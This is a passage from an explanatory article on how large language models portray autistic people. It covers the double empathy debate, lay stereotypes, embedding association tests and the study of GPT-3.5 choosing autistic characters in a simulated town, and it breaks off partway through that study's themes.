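# Stereotypes of autistic people in large language models

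## Autistic people, common beliefs about them, and language models

Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how a person communicates, senses their surroundings and copes with change. Many autistic people now use large language models, the programs that generate replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, for company, help at work and advice about dealing with others. Since 2024, researchers have tested what these models write about autism. They report that the models often portray autistic people as lacking social skill, relying on other people's patience and being better off staying at home. How much of this portrayal is stereotype depends partly on what is true of autistic people, which psychologists and autistic writers still debate.

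### What autism is, and how widely autistic people differ

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and no blood test or brain scan can confirm it. The main American manual, the DSM-5, requires lasting difficulties in social communication and interaction, together with restricted or repetitive behaviour, including fixed routines, absorbing interests and unusual reactions to sound, light or touch. In *Autism myths and facts*, the British charity Ambitious about Autism describes a set routine for dressing or eating breakfast as a way to regulate emotion, though the clinical wording can make such habits sound pointless. The charity also says that stimming (repeated movements or sounds, such as tapping the hands) can bring great joy and that nobody should force a person to stop.

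Beyond the diagnosis, autistic people may have very little in common. Some run companies or raise children, and learn only in middle age that they are autistic. Others need daily help to eat, wash and stay safe. Some talk fluently, while others speak few or no words and communicate by typing, pointing at pictures or using a speech device. Intelligence varies just as much. *Autism, thy name is man* (Brickhill, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) cites American monitoring data in which 40% of autistic females and 32% of autistic males had an intellectual disability.

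Some clinicians and parents want a separate label, "profound autism", for the people with the greatest needs. Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, dislikes the label. According to *Double Empathy On Stage* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026), he said in his keynote lecture to the International Society for Autism Research that it would add little to a description of his adult son, who needs a great deal of support, and that people would always fall on both sides of any such line. He would prefer individual assessments. Like many autistic people, Milton also prefers "autistic people" to "people with autism", a phrase that makes autism sound separable from the person.

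### Where the difficulty lies

The diagnostic criteria fit most easily with the deficit account, the view that autism consists of impairments in the autistic person that others must correct or compensate for. The best-known version of this view is that autistic people lack theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. If so, conversations fail because of the autistic speaker, and the remedy is training in eye contact and the rules of small talk.

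Disabled activists in Britain developed the social model of disability in the 1970s. It distinguishes impairment, a feature of a person's body or mind, from disability, the exclusion that results when other people arrange the world without considering such bodies and minds. *Navigating Mixed-Neurotype Dialogue* (Miller, Conner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 154 autistic adults, most of whom said their surroundings affected how they communicated. In loud or unpredictable places, they might lose words, repeat scripts or withdraw from the conversation. Under the social model, a quieter room removes part of the disability without changing the person.

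The neurodiversity view, which autistic writers began to work out in the 1990s, chiefly holds that human brains vary, that autism is one of the minority forms, and that the majority form is no more correct than the others. The view is compatible with speech therapy and round-the-clock care, though critics sometimes take it to mean that autistic people need no help. In practice, people combine it with other views. Someone can believe that autism involves real impairments, that noise and hostility make those impairments far worse, and that an autistic life is not a lesser one.

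### The double empathy problem

Milton (2012), in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, placed the difficulty in the relation between two people rather than in the autistic person. He defined the double empathy problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which grows as their ways of perceiving the world diverge. The problem is double because both people have it. An autistic speaker may miss what a non-autistic listener is hinting at, while the listener's guesses about the speaker's motives are often, in Milton's phrase, "wildly inaccurate". Non-autistic people seldom notice their half because most people they meet resemble them, and they can blame the other person when a conversation fails. Autistic people experience such failures routinely. Milton thought that many of them had gained more insight into non-autistic society than non-autistic people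 had into them, perhaps because they needed it to get by.

He accepts that autistic people often misread others, but argues that the misreading goes both ways. Later researchers inferred from this that two autistic people should understand each other better than an autistic and a non-autistic person do. The deficit account does not make this prediction.

Milton proposed the idea as sociology, and experiments came later. Of its claims, they best support the one that non-autistic people misjudge autistic people. In *Do you feel me?* (2024), 81 adults judged what autistic and non-autistic narrators were feeling, and did worse with the autistic narrators. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025), a pooled analysis of many experiments, concerns the less favourable first impressions that observers tend to form of autistic people. However, *Do you feel me?* also cites work with photographs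 of faces in which autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic observers at recognising autistic expressions. If a mismatch between the two groups were the whole explanation, the autistic observers should have done better.

The evidence for the prediction about matched pairs is weaker. Its best-known support is a 2020 experiment modeled on the children's game Telephone. A researcher told a story to the first participant in a chain, who retold it to the second, and so on. The 72 participants were divided into autistic chains, non-autistic chains and mixed chains that alternated between the two. Autistic chains kept as much of the story as non-autistic chains did. Mixed chains lost detail faster, and the people in them reported less rapport.

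Several of the same researchers then repeated the work in a larger, preregistered study. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested 311 adults, 154 of them autistic, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. Each chain had six places and passed on one fictional and one factual passage. Mixed chains did no worse than the others on either passage. The data favoured a statistical model that ignored the type of chain, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional passage and 125 for the factual one. This is positive evidence that the type of chain made little difference.

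These results are awkward for both sides. Autistic people passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic people did, which would be surprising if autistic people had a general deficit in communication. Autistic chains did lose the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic ones, but nobody had predicted this effect and it only just reached significance. However, the breakdown in mixed chains that had made the first experiment famous did not appear. The rapport ratings did little to support the thesis either. On a scale from 0 to 500, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains, so autistic and mixed chains hardly differed. Listeners who knew whether their partner was autistic gave ratings about 20 points higher than listeners who did not.

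Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have obscured the effect, since people can also match or differ in age, gender and ethnicity. Younger participants may also have masked (hidden their autistic traits to fit in). Retelling a passage is also a one-way task, unlike ordinary conversation. These conjectures are reasonable, but other tasks have produced similar results. Mixed chains again did no worse than matched ones in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, where participants passed on visual and spatial information instead of a story. In *Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match*, 62 adults worked in pairs to put abstract figures in the right order, once with a partner of their own neurotype (autistic or non-autistic) and once with a partner of the other. Matched pairs were no more efficient than mixed pairs.

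*Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026) reports the strongest result against Milton's thesis. Its 106 participants, 55 of them autistic, watched filmed conversations and guessed what the people on screen had been thinking. The researchers checked these guesses against the thoughts those people had written down after the conversations. Autistic viewers had no advantage in reading autistic people and were less accurate overall than non-autistic viewers. But every filmed conversation paired an autistic person with a non-autistic one, so no viewer saw how autistic people behave among themselves. *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, a 2026 study led by Yonat Rum that used the same kind of task, found what the researchers call "partial support" for the thesis.

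The evidence on how people feel in such encounters supports the thesis better. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, had 143 adults build towers in groups of four for five minutes. Members of all-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than members of mixed groups did. Autistic participants reported lower rapport with non-autistic people, while non-autistic participants' ratings stayed much the same.

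In *The double empathy problem*, Livingston and colleagues (2024) object more to how loosely the idea is defined than to any single result. A testable theory needs a clear concept, a sound way to measure it, and a prediction that follows, and they find the concept itself unclear because researchers conflate double empathy with many other things. They advise against using the thesis in practical settings until the research is firmer. That warning would also apply to the proposal by Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, to build the thesis into language models.

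Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the deficit account would fail the same scrutiny. They cite a review that found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research. They also point out that common measures often treat non-autistic behaviour, such as eye contact, as the sign of empathy, and so may count autism itself as a lack of empathy. This criticism is fair, but their handling of contrary data is less convincing. They argue that the thesis can survive cases where two autistic people fail to understand each other, because autistic people grow up among non-autistic norms and may bring those norms to their interactions with each other. That may be so, but defenders of the thesis should then say what result would count against it. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism reports a milder answer from Milton, who said that the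 idea began as sociological theory and does need refining.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that non-autistic people misjudge autistic people, and fair though uneven evidence that autistic people feel more at ease with one another. The evidence that mixed pairs communicate less accurately is weak. None of this supports a return to the simple deficit account. Average differences in social functioning are real, and Peking University's *PKU Research Reveals Hierarchical Structure of Social Functioning Differences in Autism* (2026) presents the largest pooled analysis of them so far, but an average cannot show who misunderstood whom in a given conversation. The experiments on matched and mixed pairs relied mostly on speaking adults, generally without an intellectual disability, so they provide almost no evidence about autistic people who do not speak.

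### What non-autistic people believe

About one person in a hundred in the UK is autistic, so most people have little direct contact to go on and may fall back on stereotypes, traits that they ascribe to individuals because of their group. Wood and Freeth (2016), in *Students’ Stereotypes of Autism*, asked students at a British university to list the traits that society associates with autism. They analysed the answers of 163 students who were not autistic and had no autistic relative or close friend. These were the ten most frequent kinds of answer:

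| Trait | Share of students naming it |
|---|---|
| Poor social skills | 56.1% |
| Introverted and withdrawn | 31.7% |
| Poor communication | 29.3% |
| Difficult personality or behaviour | 28.0% |
| Poor emotional intelligence | 23.2% |
| Special abilities | 18.3% |
| High intelligence | 16.5% |
| Awkward | 12.8% |
| Obsessive | 12.8% |
| Low intelligence | 12.2% |

The question was about society's beliefs, so the percentages reflect what students thought other people believe, which may be harsher than their own views. Another 42 students rated the traits from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). The ten traits averaged 2.87, compared with 4.46 for traits that people commonly associate with non-disabled people. Only two of the ten were rated as positive, which the researchers' laboratory blog, Sheffield Autism Research (2016), lists as high intelligence and special abilities.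 Even these two are misleading, because autistic characters in film and television nearly always have a savant skill (an isolated, exceptional talent), while research cited by Wood and Freeth puts the share of autistic people who have one below 30%.

The list includes both high and low intelligence. Wood and Freeth allow that this could reflect the real range of ability among autistic people, but the list omits average intelligence, which many autistic people have. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, describe other contradictions. Popular television presents the autistic person as a genius, yet people use "autistic" as an insult meaning stupid. They also think of autistic people as robotic and unfeeling, yet liable to violent outbursts. Contradictory stereotypes are hard to dislodge because almost anything an autistic person does will confirm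 one of them. Wohn and colleagues add creativity and honesty to the flattering stereotypes, and consider these harmful too because they obscure the differences between autistic people.

People usually imagine an autistic person as male, as in *Rain Man* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Brickhill and colleagues had 300 people use two keys to sort first names and personality traits as fast as they could. Participants tended to be quicker when male names shared a key with words such as "rigid" and "reserved" than when female names did, which suggests they associated autism with men. Clinicians diagnose about three times as many males as females, but that ratio may partly reflect the same association. A study that followed the infant siblings of autistic children, and so did not depend on anyone's decision to refer a child, found only 1.65 autistic boys for every autistic girl.

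### How a chat model is made and prompted

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers gather an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads some of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "autistic people often struggle with", it might give "social" a high probability and "gravel" almost none. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can reproduce grammar, facts and turns of phrase, including those of people who write about autism. Park and colleagues note that models trained this way often reflect prevailing attitudes towards disabled people.

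A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on the choices of human raters, or other models, who compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. In a common version, developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chat model until its answers score well. What the chat model writes about autistic people therefore depends on the raters' preferences as well as on the text it was first trained on.

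A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model. The model generates its reply one token at a time, usually with some randomness among the likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Researchers therefore run a prompt many times and compare how often each kind of answer appears.

A persona prompt instructs the model to invent, describe or speak as a person with given traits. Wohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which models took on a persona and decided whether to evacuate in a flood. The models chose to evacuate more often when the persona was a woman. A disclosure is a user's statement about themselves, as in "I'm autistic. Should I go to my colleague's party?" The model is then answering an autistic person rather than portraying one. Some autistic users disclose because they want advice that fits them. Others don't, because they fear that the model will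 stigmatize them as people have, or that the information will leak.

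## What it means to say that a language model holds a stereotype

Researchers may use the word "stereotype" for any of four findings about a language model. One is a poor result on a persona prompt, which tests how the model portrays autistic people. Another is a poor result on a disclosure test, which shows how the model treats a person it has been told is autistic. The other two are an association between words inside the model and the model's agreement with a general statement such as "autistic people are cold". Each finding needs its own evidence, because a model can show one without the others.

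### One character, four findings

A language model's internal numbers may place the word "autistic" nearer to "loner" than to "sociable". This association need never affect what the model writes about a particular autistic person. The model may also disagree with the general statement that autistic people dislike company. If a user asks whether it is true, the model may reply that autistic people vary and that many have close friends.

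The user next asks a hundred times for a short story about an autistic lift engineer. In 95 of the stories, the engineer eats lunch alone and has no friends. Any one of these stories could be true of somebody. The stereotype is the pattern across them, which a reader can see only by reading them together. Park and colleagues look for such patterns in conversations that a model writes for several characters.

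Finally, Nadia herself writes to the model, says that she is autistic and asks whether to go for a drink after choir practice. If the model gives her the same answer it gives every other singer, it is not treating her differently, whatever it wrote in the stories. A model may also write varied, sociable autistic characters and still tell Nadia to go home.

Experiments on other groups have found splits of this kind. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues (2024) found no bias in GPT-4 on three standard tests. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, the kind of timed sorting task that Brickhill and colleagues used with names and traits. In the version for chat models, the model gets a list of words and writes one of two names or group labels after each. GPT-4 paired the words along stereotyped lines. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender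 Populations* (2026) used the same task with the labels "cisgender" and "transgender". A model scores 1 if it gives every positive word to "cisgender" and every negative word to "transgender". The models showed no bias when asked outright, but most of their scores on the pairing task were above zero. Because the task forces a choice on every word, it may make a weak association look strong.

Despite these results, models can show strong bias when a prompt names a group openly. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on a variety of Dutch shared by speakers of several ethnic backgrounds. Bias scores rose when the prompt stated the ethnic background of the names instead of leaving the model to infer it, and scores in the larger models came close to the maximum.

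The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) sorts the evidence into word association, generated text and decisions. These match three of the four findings about Nadia. The fourth, agreement with a general statement, is what researchers usually call explicit bias. In *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations their model generated portrayed autistic people as lacking social awareness, but that mentioning autism in the prompt reduced the bias in some scenarios.

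### How researchers measure an association

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or sentence. Words or sentences with related meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The model learns these numbers from how words occur in text. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* gives the example of "king", which often appears near "queen", "reign" and "crown". A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method, and each word can then be drawn as an arrow on graph paper.

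Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, we multiply the two words' first numbers, multiply their second numbers, add the results, and divide the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. If "autistic" is (3, 4) and "truthful" is (5, 0), the two products are 15 and 0, and each arrow is 5 long, so the similarity is 15/(5 × 5), or 0.60.

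A single similarity is hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance what an ordinary value would be. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) therefore compares a word's closeness to two opposed sets of words. *The Moral Choice Machine* gives the formula for a word w and sets A and B:

s(w, A, B) = (average cosine similarity of w to the words in A) − (average cosine similarity of w to the words in B)

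Let A be "honest" and "truthful", and B be "deceitful" and "evasive". With invented numbers, and "left-handed" for comparison, the similarities are:

| Word | Its numbers | Similarity to "autistic" (3, 4) | Similarity to "left-handed" (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | (4, −3) | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| truthful | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| deceitful | (0, 5) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| evasive | (−3, 4) | 0.28 | 0.00 |

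"Autistic" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the honest words and 0.54 to the dishonest ones, so its score is −0.24. The score for "left-handed" is +0.24. A negative score means only that a word is closer, on average, to the dishonest words than to the honest ones. It can still be close to a particular honest word, as "autistic" is to "truthful", with a similarity of 0.60.

The full test uses several words for each of two groups. It takes the difference between the groups' average scores and usually divides it by the spread of the individual scores. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* used a simpler version, with only one group, to check whether words such as "robot" lie nearer to words for high or low competence. May and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended the test to sentences by putting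 each word into a plain template such as "This is a...". They warned that their test can confirm a bias but cannot show that a model has none.

A score that shows an association can also mislead. The simplest embeddings record which words appear near each other and capture little of what a sentence asserts, so a thousand articles stating that autistic people are rarely deceitful could move "autistic" closer to "deceitful". Models that process whole sentences handle this better, though not perfectly.

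Two groups with the same score may also have quite different stereotypes, as Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) showed in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*. When ChatGPT listed traits that American culture associates with various groups, its lists for unemployed people and welfare recipients were about equally cold, but traits to do with warmth or coldness took up much more of the list for welfare recipients. Across all the groups, the warmth or coldness of these traits explained only about 5% of the variation in how much of the list they filled. An embedding test could thus score "autistic" and "accountant" as equally unsociable, even if a model describing autistic people wrote about little besides that trait.

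### The embedding tests on autism

Brandsen, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, applied these methods to words for autism, ADHD, schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and related conditions. They tested 11 encoders, the models or parts of models that turn text into embeddings. A review by Kim, Gonzalez Pacheco and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, lists them. Nine were compact models built to compare sentences or match questions with documents, such as all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1. The other two were a model from OpenAI and GPT-2, a text generator from 2019.

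The study used 16 tests to measure how strongly the words for each condition were associated with danger, disease, badness and other negative ideas. Wohn and colleagues later adapted the word lists for their work on advice, and their versions give an idea of the contrasts. For danger, they contrasted "scary", "violent" and "threatening" with "calm", "safe" and "peaceful", and for obsessiveness, "fixated" and "inflexible" with "easygoing" and "flexible".

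Brandsen and colleagues averaged each test over all 11 encoders and found generally high levels of bias. Kim and colleagues report that the tests on slurs, violence and obsessiveness had the highest averages for the neurodivergence terms as a whole. For autism, Wohn and colleagues single out the associations with danger or violence and with obsessiveness. Bias varied between encoders, so a high average does not show that every encoder had the association.

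The tests of strengths gave less predictable results. On average, the encoders associated autism negatively with words for honesty, which many people regard as a common strength of autistic people. Brandsen and colleagues also devised a test for whole sentences, the sentence similarity ratio test. In this test, "I have autism" and "I have epilepsy" had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber".

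These results are now historical, because the encoders are years older than the chat models of 2026, most were far smaller, and developers have since changed both the training text and the later training. *You must not fool yourself* still cites findings of this kind as evidence about general-purpose language models. The findings are good evidence that text from before 2024 linked autism with danger and fixation closely enough for many encoders to learn the association. New tests are needed to show what a current chat model writes about Nadia, or to her. Wohn and colleagues found that even in models from 2024 and 2025, associations like these only partly explained how advice changed when a user disclosed autism.

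### What a finding needs before it shows a stereotype

To show that a model holds a stereotype of autistic people, a researcher needs a comparison in which only the label changes. "I have autism" and "I am a bank robber" also differ in their verbs and in the kind of thing they describe. "I have autism" has the same form as "I have influenza", and its embedding might lie near those of disease words for that reason alone. "I am autistic" and "I am left-handed" make a cleaner pair. In a test of a chat model, both versions of the prompt should include a sentence about the user, since any personal detail may change the answer.

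The effect must also be specific to autism, rather than a response to any unusual or medical label. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, had BERT, an early language model, suggest words to complete sentences about people with various disabilities. The suggestions had a negative tone 35% of the time for phrases about impaired mobility, 34% for cerebral palsy, 16% for epilepsy and 9% for Down's syndrome, compared with 18% for people without disabilities. A study of only one of these disabilities could therefore have misjudged how the model treats disabled people in general.

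The same check works on the invented embeddings. If "epileptic" is (5, 12), its honesty score is −0.65, much lower than the −0.24 for "autistic". The lean towards dishonesty would then seem to apply to medical labels in general. In the study by Brandsen and colleagues, the sentence about epilepsy had much the same result as the sentence about autism, which suggests that wording about disability is part of the cause. Such a general association may still be harmful, but it is not a stereotype of autistic people in particular.

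A word's frequency can affect its embedding, so studies need to account for rare words. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia*, a study of group names, checked that the names it compared were about equally common. The Dutch study counted only the dialect words that each model could correctly paraphrase. This lowered the bias scores but did not eliminate them, so unfamiliar words explained only part of the effect.

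A stereotype also has to attribute a specific trait to a group. Nicolas and Caliskan treat a general association with positive or negative words as a measure of attitude or prejudice, and reserve "stereotype" for beliefs about what a group's members are like. By that standard, a link between autism and "bad" is evidence of hostility, while a link with "inflexible" could be a stereotype. Wohn and colleagues tested for one such trait, introversion. They described the user as introverted in some prompts and extroverted in others, then checked whether disclosing autism changed the advice in the same way as describing the user as introverted.

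General statements can favor one view of autism without naming any trait. *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* graded answers about autism from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. In the United States and England, between 57% and 71% of each chatbot's answers used mainly medical language, and at most 2% used mainly the language of neurodiversity. Medical language fits the deficit account well, but an answer that uses it may still explain carefully that autistic people differ from one another.

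Finally, the researcher has to explain why the difference is wrong, since measuring it does not show that it is. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains that the same kind of test finds that embeddings link flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Few people would consider that difference unjust.

### What studies mean by "bias"

Researchers who study bias in language software have often not explained why the behaviour they call biased is harmful. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on such bias, 54 of them about embeddings. It found that 16% gave only a vague motive for the work or none, and that 32% had no apparent moral motive and often focused instead on how well the software performed. Even papers with a clear motive often failed to explain which behaviour was harmful,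 in what way and to whom.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm is an unfair share of something, as when software ranks Nadia's job application lower because she mentions autism. A representational harm is a demeaning or false picture of a group, as would occur if readers learned from the hundred stories that autistic people have no friends. About a fifth of the papers they reviewed named allocational harm as a motive, but only four of the 146 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to be justified by later effects that nobody had measured, such as unfair sorting of job applications.

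They recommend that researchers treat a demeaning portrayal as a harm in its own right, state their moral reasoning openly and learn from the people affected. The survey covers work only up to May 2020, before chat models were in wide use, but the habit it describes has lasted. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, call a system biased if any widely accepted fairness measure finds a disparity above zero for a protected group. This definition is easy to apply and catches unfair lending and unequal error rates. But it counts every such disparity as bias without requiring an argument that the disparity is wrong. If a model suggested a quieter café to Nadia after she had complained of noise, it would produce a disparity, but she might be glad of the suggestion.

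Brandsen and colleagues make a good case about honesty, because the association contradicts a strength that many people recognise in autistic people. Their case about disease is weaker, because autism is a medical diagnosis. Ordinary, accurate text about it will often mention medicine, so a link with disease words need not imply that autism is an illness to cure.

### Hard cases

Even a true average becomes a stereotype when people apply it to every member of a group. Suppose that 60 of every 100 autistic adults would rather spend Friday evening at home, compared with 40 of every 100 other adults. It would then be correct to say that autistic people are more likely to prefer a night in, but assuming that Nadia will want one because she is autistic would be a poor guess, since the same assumption would be wrong for 40 of every 100 autistic adults. An autistic woman whom Wohn and colleagues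 interviewed described this error in a model's advice: "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody."

For models that generate text, Ahmad and colleagues define a stereotype as a gap between the model's average and the true one. With the invented figures above, a model that sent 98 of 100 autistic characters home on Friday would be stereotyping by this definition. But a model could match the average and still write every character as the same mildly reserved person. Researchers therefore need to check the spread as well as the average, but for most traits nobody has good figures on how autistic people vary.

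Flattering traits are harder to classify. Brandsen and colleagues counted a negative association between autism and honesty as bias, but a strong positive association would also be a stereotype. Both stereotypes exist. Some non-autistic people wrongly distrust autistic people, and an autistic employee could be harmed if a colleague assumed she was too honest to keep a secret. Researchers who count any score other than zero as bias will nearly always find some, so they should state in advance which belief they are testing for and what harm it does.

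A stereotype is hardest to identify when a character speaks as a real autistic person might. For example, a model might write a character named Nadia who says, "I love my friends, but parties wear me out, and I need a day alone afterwards." Many autistic people have said something similar, so that line shouldn't be marked as a stereotype, and a model that never wrote it would leave out a common experience. Evidence of a stereotype has to come from many characters. If nearly all the autistic characters dread parties and few have any other desires, while otherwise identical non-autistic characters have hobbies and ambitions and make jokes, then the model is reducing autistic people to one trait, even though each line is believable.

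### "Holds" and "believes"

Researchers often describe these patterns in psychological terms. Wohn and colleagues designed scenarios to test "whether LLMs believe autistic users have the stereotypical trait". A person's belief usually shows in what they say, infer and do, and responds to evidence. The experiments on chat models do not find such consistency. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT sorted a list of words between "Sara" and "John" along stereotyped lines, then pointed out the bias in its own list when asked a follow-up question. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some of these biases shrink when a model reasons at length before it answers.

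People are inconsistent too, and many who sincerely reject a stereotype still sort words in line with it. Psychologists disagree about whether this reveals a hidden prejudice or only a memory of which ideas tend to occur together. *Inference-Time Reasoning* describes the second view, that such associations come from regularities in a person's surroundings. That account fits a language model more easily than a person, because a model is first trained to predict text from regularities in text. The evidence from embeddings supports only this account, since it shows that two lists of numbers point in similar directions, and calling the encoder prejudiced adds nothing to that measurement.

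Saying that a chat model "holds" a stereotype is more defensible when its answers lean the same way across many wordings, tasks and settings. A pattern that stable lets people predict the model's answers in new cases, which is much of what they want from a statement about belief. Few studies test that widely, and most support a narrower claim, such as that a model more often advised a user to stay at home after she said she was autistic. Other researchers can check that claim without taking a view on machine minds.

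## Lack of social competence and lack of empathy

When Wood and Freeth asked students what society thinks of autistic people, poor social skills ranked first and poor emotional intelligence fifth. Researchers have since reported that language models repeat both stereotypes. These results are hard to interpret, partly because "socially inept" and "lacking empathy" can each refer to several difficulties, and a person may have one without the others.

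### Skill, interest and two kinds of empathy

Suppose a friend of Nadia's fails an audition and says, in a flat voice, that she is fine. Nadia believes her. The next day another singer mentions that the friend cried all the way home, and Nadia feels wretched for the rest of the evening. She badly wants to help but can't think what to say, so she sends her friend a list of other choirs holding auditions.

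Nadia failed to read her friend's feelings, but shared them strongly once she knew of them. Psychologists call reading others' feelings cognitive empathy, which overlaps with theory of mind, and sharing them affective empathy. Nadia was interested in her friend throughout. Her difficulty at the end was with social skill, which means knowing what to say or do so that an encounter goes well. Social competence is the ability to understand others and deal with them effectively. It includes social skill and cognitive empathy, but not the wish for company.

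A con artist has the opposite profile. He reads his victims well and charms them easily, but feels nothing for them. He would do better than Nadia on a test that asks what a character in a story is feeling, but few people would say that he has more empathy than she does.

Onlookers confuse different reasons for avoiding people because they see only the behaviour. Someone who leaves a party early may be struggling to make conversation, bored by the guests or in pain from the music. *Whose Expertise Is It?* (2017) reports that non-autistic lay people often define autism by its social difficulties alone and overlook the sensory ones. Autistic people say that sensory and motor difficulties contribute to the social ones. Any test for the stereotype of "poor social skills", including the one that Wohn and colleagues applied to advice, therefore has to rule out other reasons for avoiding people.

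The distinction also limits what research on autistic people can show. In the 2026 experiment with filmed conversations, autistic viewers were on average less accurate at guessing what people had been thinking. That result does not support the belief that autistic people are cold or would rather be alone.

### Choosing the autistic character

Park, Min and colleagues (2025), in *As an Autistic Person Myself*, examined how GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time of the study, describes autistic characters. They borrowed the setting from an earlier experiment in which characters run by a language model live in a small virtual town with a café, a college and a pharmacy. In the first prompt, they gave the model three names, an age range and the places in the town, and told it to invent each person's job, traits, routine and home. In the second, they told it to choose one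 of the three to be autistic, explain the choice and update the description if needed.

Each group consisted of three women, two women and one man, one woman and two men, or three men. Each combination had one version with ages from 18 to 35 and another with ages from 18 to 65, which made eight cases. The researchers ran each case 100 times, each time in a new session, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

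The second prompt makes the results harder to interpret. A model that must pick somebody and give a reason will nearly always produce a generalisation about autistic people, and so would a human writer given the same instructions. Asking the model to update the description also encourages it to add differences. The study had no comparison in which the model chose a left-handed or dyslexic character, so it cannot show how much of the resulting description is specific to autism.

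### Men, women and software engineers

The model chose a man in 576 of the 800 trials (72%) and a woman in 224. Park and colleagues note that this agrees with research suggesting about three autistic males for every autistic female, but the agreement comes from the study's design. Half of the trials offered people of only one gender, so the model had to choose 200 women and 200 men. Only the other 400 trials could reveal a gender preference, and in those the model chose 376 men and 24 women.

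| Group | Trials | Men chosen | Women chosen | Men expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three women | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Two women, one man | 200 | 179 | 21 | 67 |
| One woman, two men | 200 | 197 | 3 | 133 |
| Three men | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All groups | 800 | 576 | 224 | 400 |

In the mixed groups, the model therefore chose a man 94% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. That is nearly 16 men for every woman, about five times the real ratio. The design also makes a strong preference hard to see, because even a model that picked a man whenever one was available would have chosen 600 men in 800 trials, exactly three to one. The model's seemingly realistic overall ratio is close to the most extreme result the experiment could produce.

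The two middle rows of the table are reconstructed from the chi-square statistic of 14.362 that the paper reports for the mixed groups. With 24 women chosen in total, only a split of 21 and 3 gives that value, and the 21 presumably belong to the groups with two women. The statistic compares the two kinds of mixed group with each other, so it does not test whether the model preferred men to women, as the paper implies. That preference hardly needs a test, because random choice would have produced about 200 men, with a standard deviation of about 9, and the model chose 376.

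Whether gender itself drove the choice is less clear. GPT-3.5 had given each character a job before being told that one of them would be autistic. Among the characters it chose, the men were more often software engineers or data analysts and the women more often nurses or pharmacists. The chosen characters had more technical jobs, and fewer jobs in design or marketing, than those it passed over. In one answer, GPT-3.5 justified choosing a software engineer named Klaus by writing that he "already possesses traits that are commonly associated with autism". The model may have favoured men, or it may have favoured engineers and chosen more men because it had made most of the engineers male. The researchers call the finding on jobs preliminary because they did not control which jobs the characters had. An experiment that gave all three characters the same job would separate the two explanations.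 It would also need many more names, since the script used names from the earlier virtual town and some of the preference may be due to those names.

The researchers had predicted that the model would follow a stereotype and choose younger characters, but the autistic characters were on average about three years older than the others in both age ranges.

### What the model wrote about them

To analyze the written explanations, two researchers sorted 200 of the 800 answers by theme, 25 from each case. On a trial batch of 40, their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They describe four main themes with words such as "often" and "frequently" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how many answers contained a given idea.

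The first theme is social awkwardness. Autistic characters misread social cues, find it hard to build relationships and spend most of their time alone. One answer suggests making a character "more socially awkward" instead of introverted, which would replace a preference for less company with a lack of social skill. Other answers treat introversion itself as a reflection of autism.

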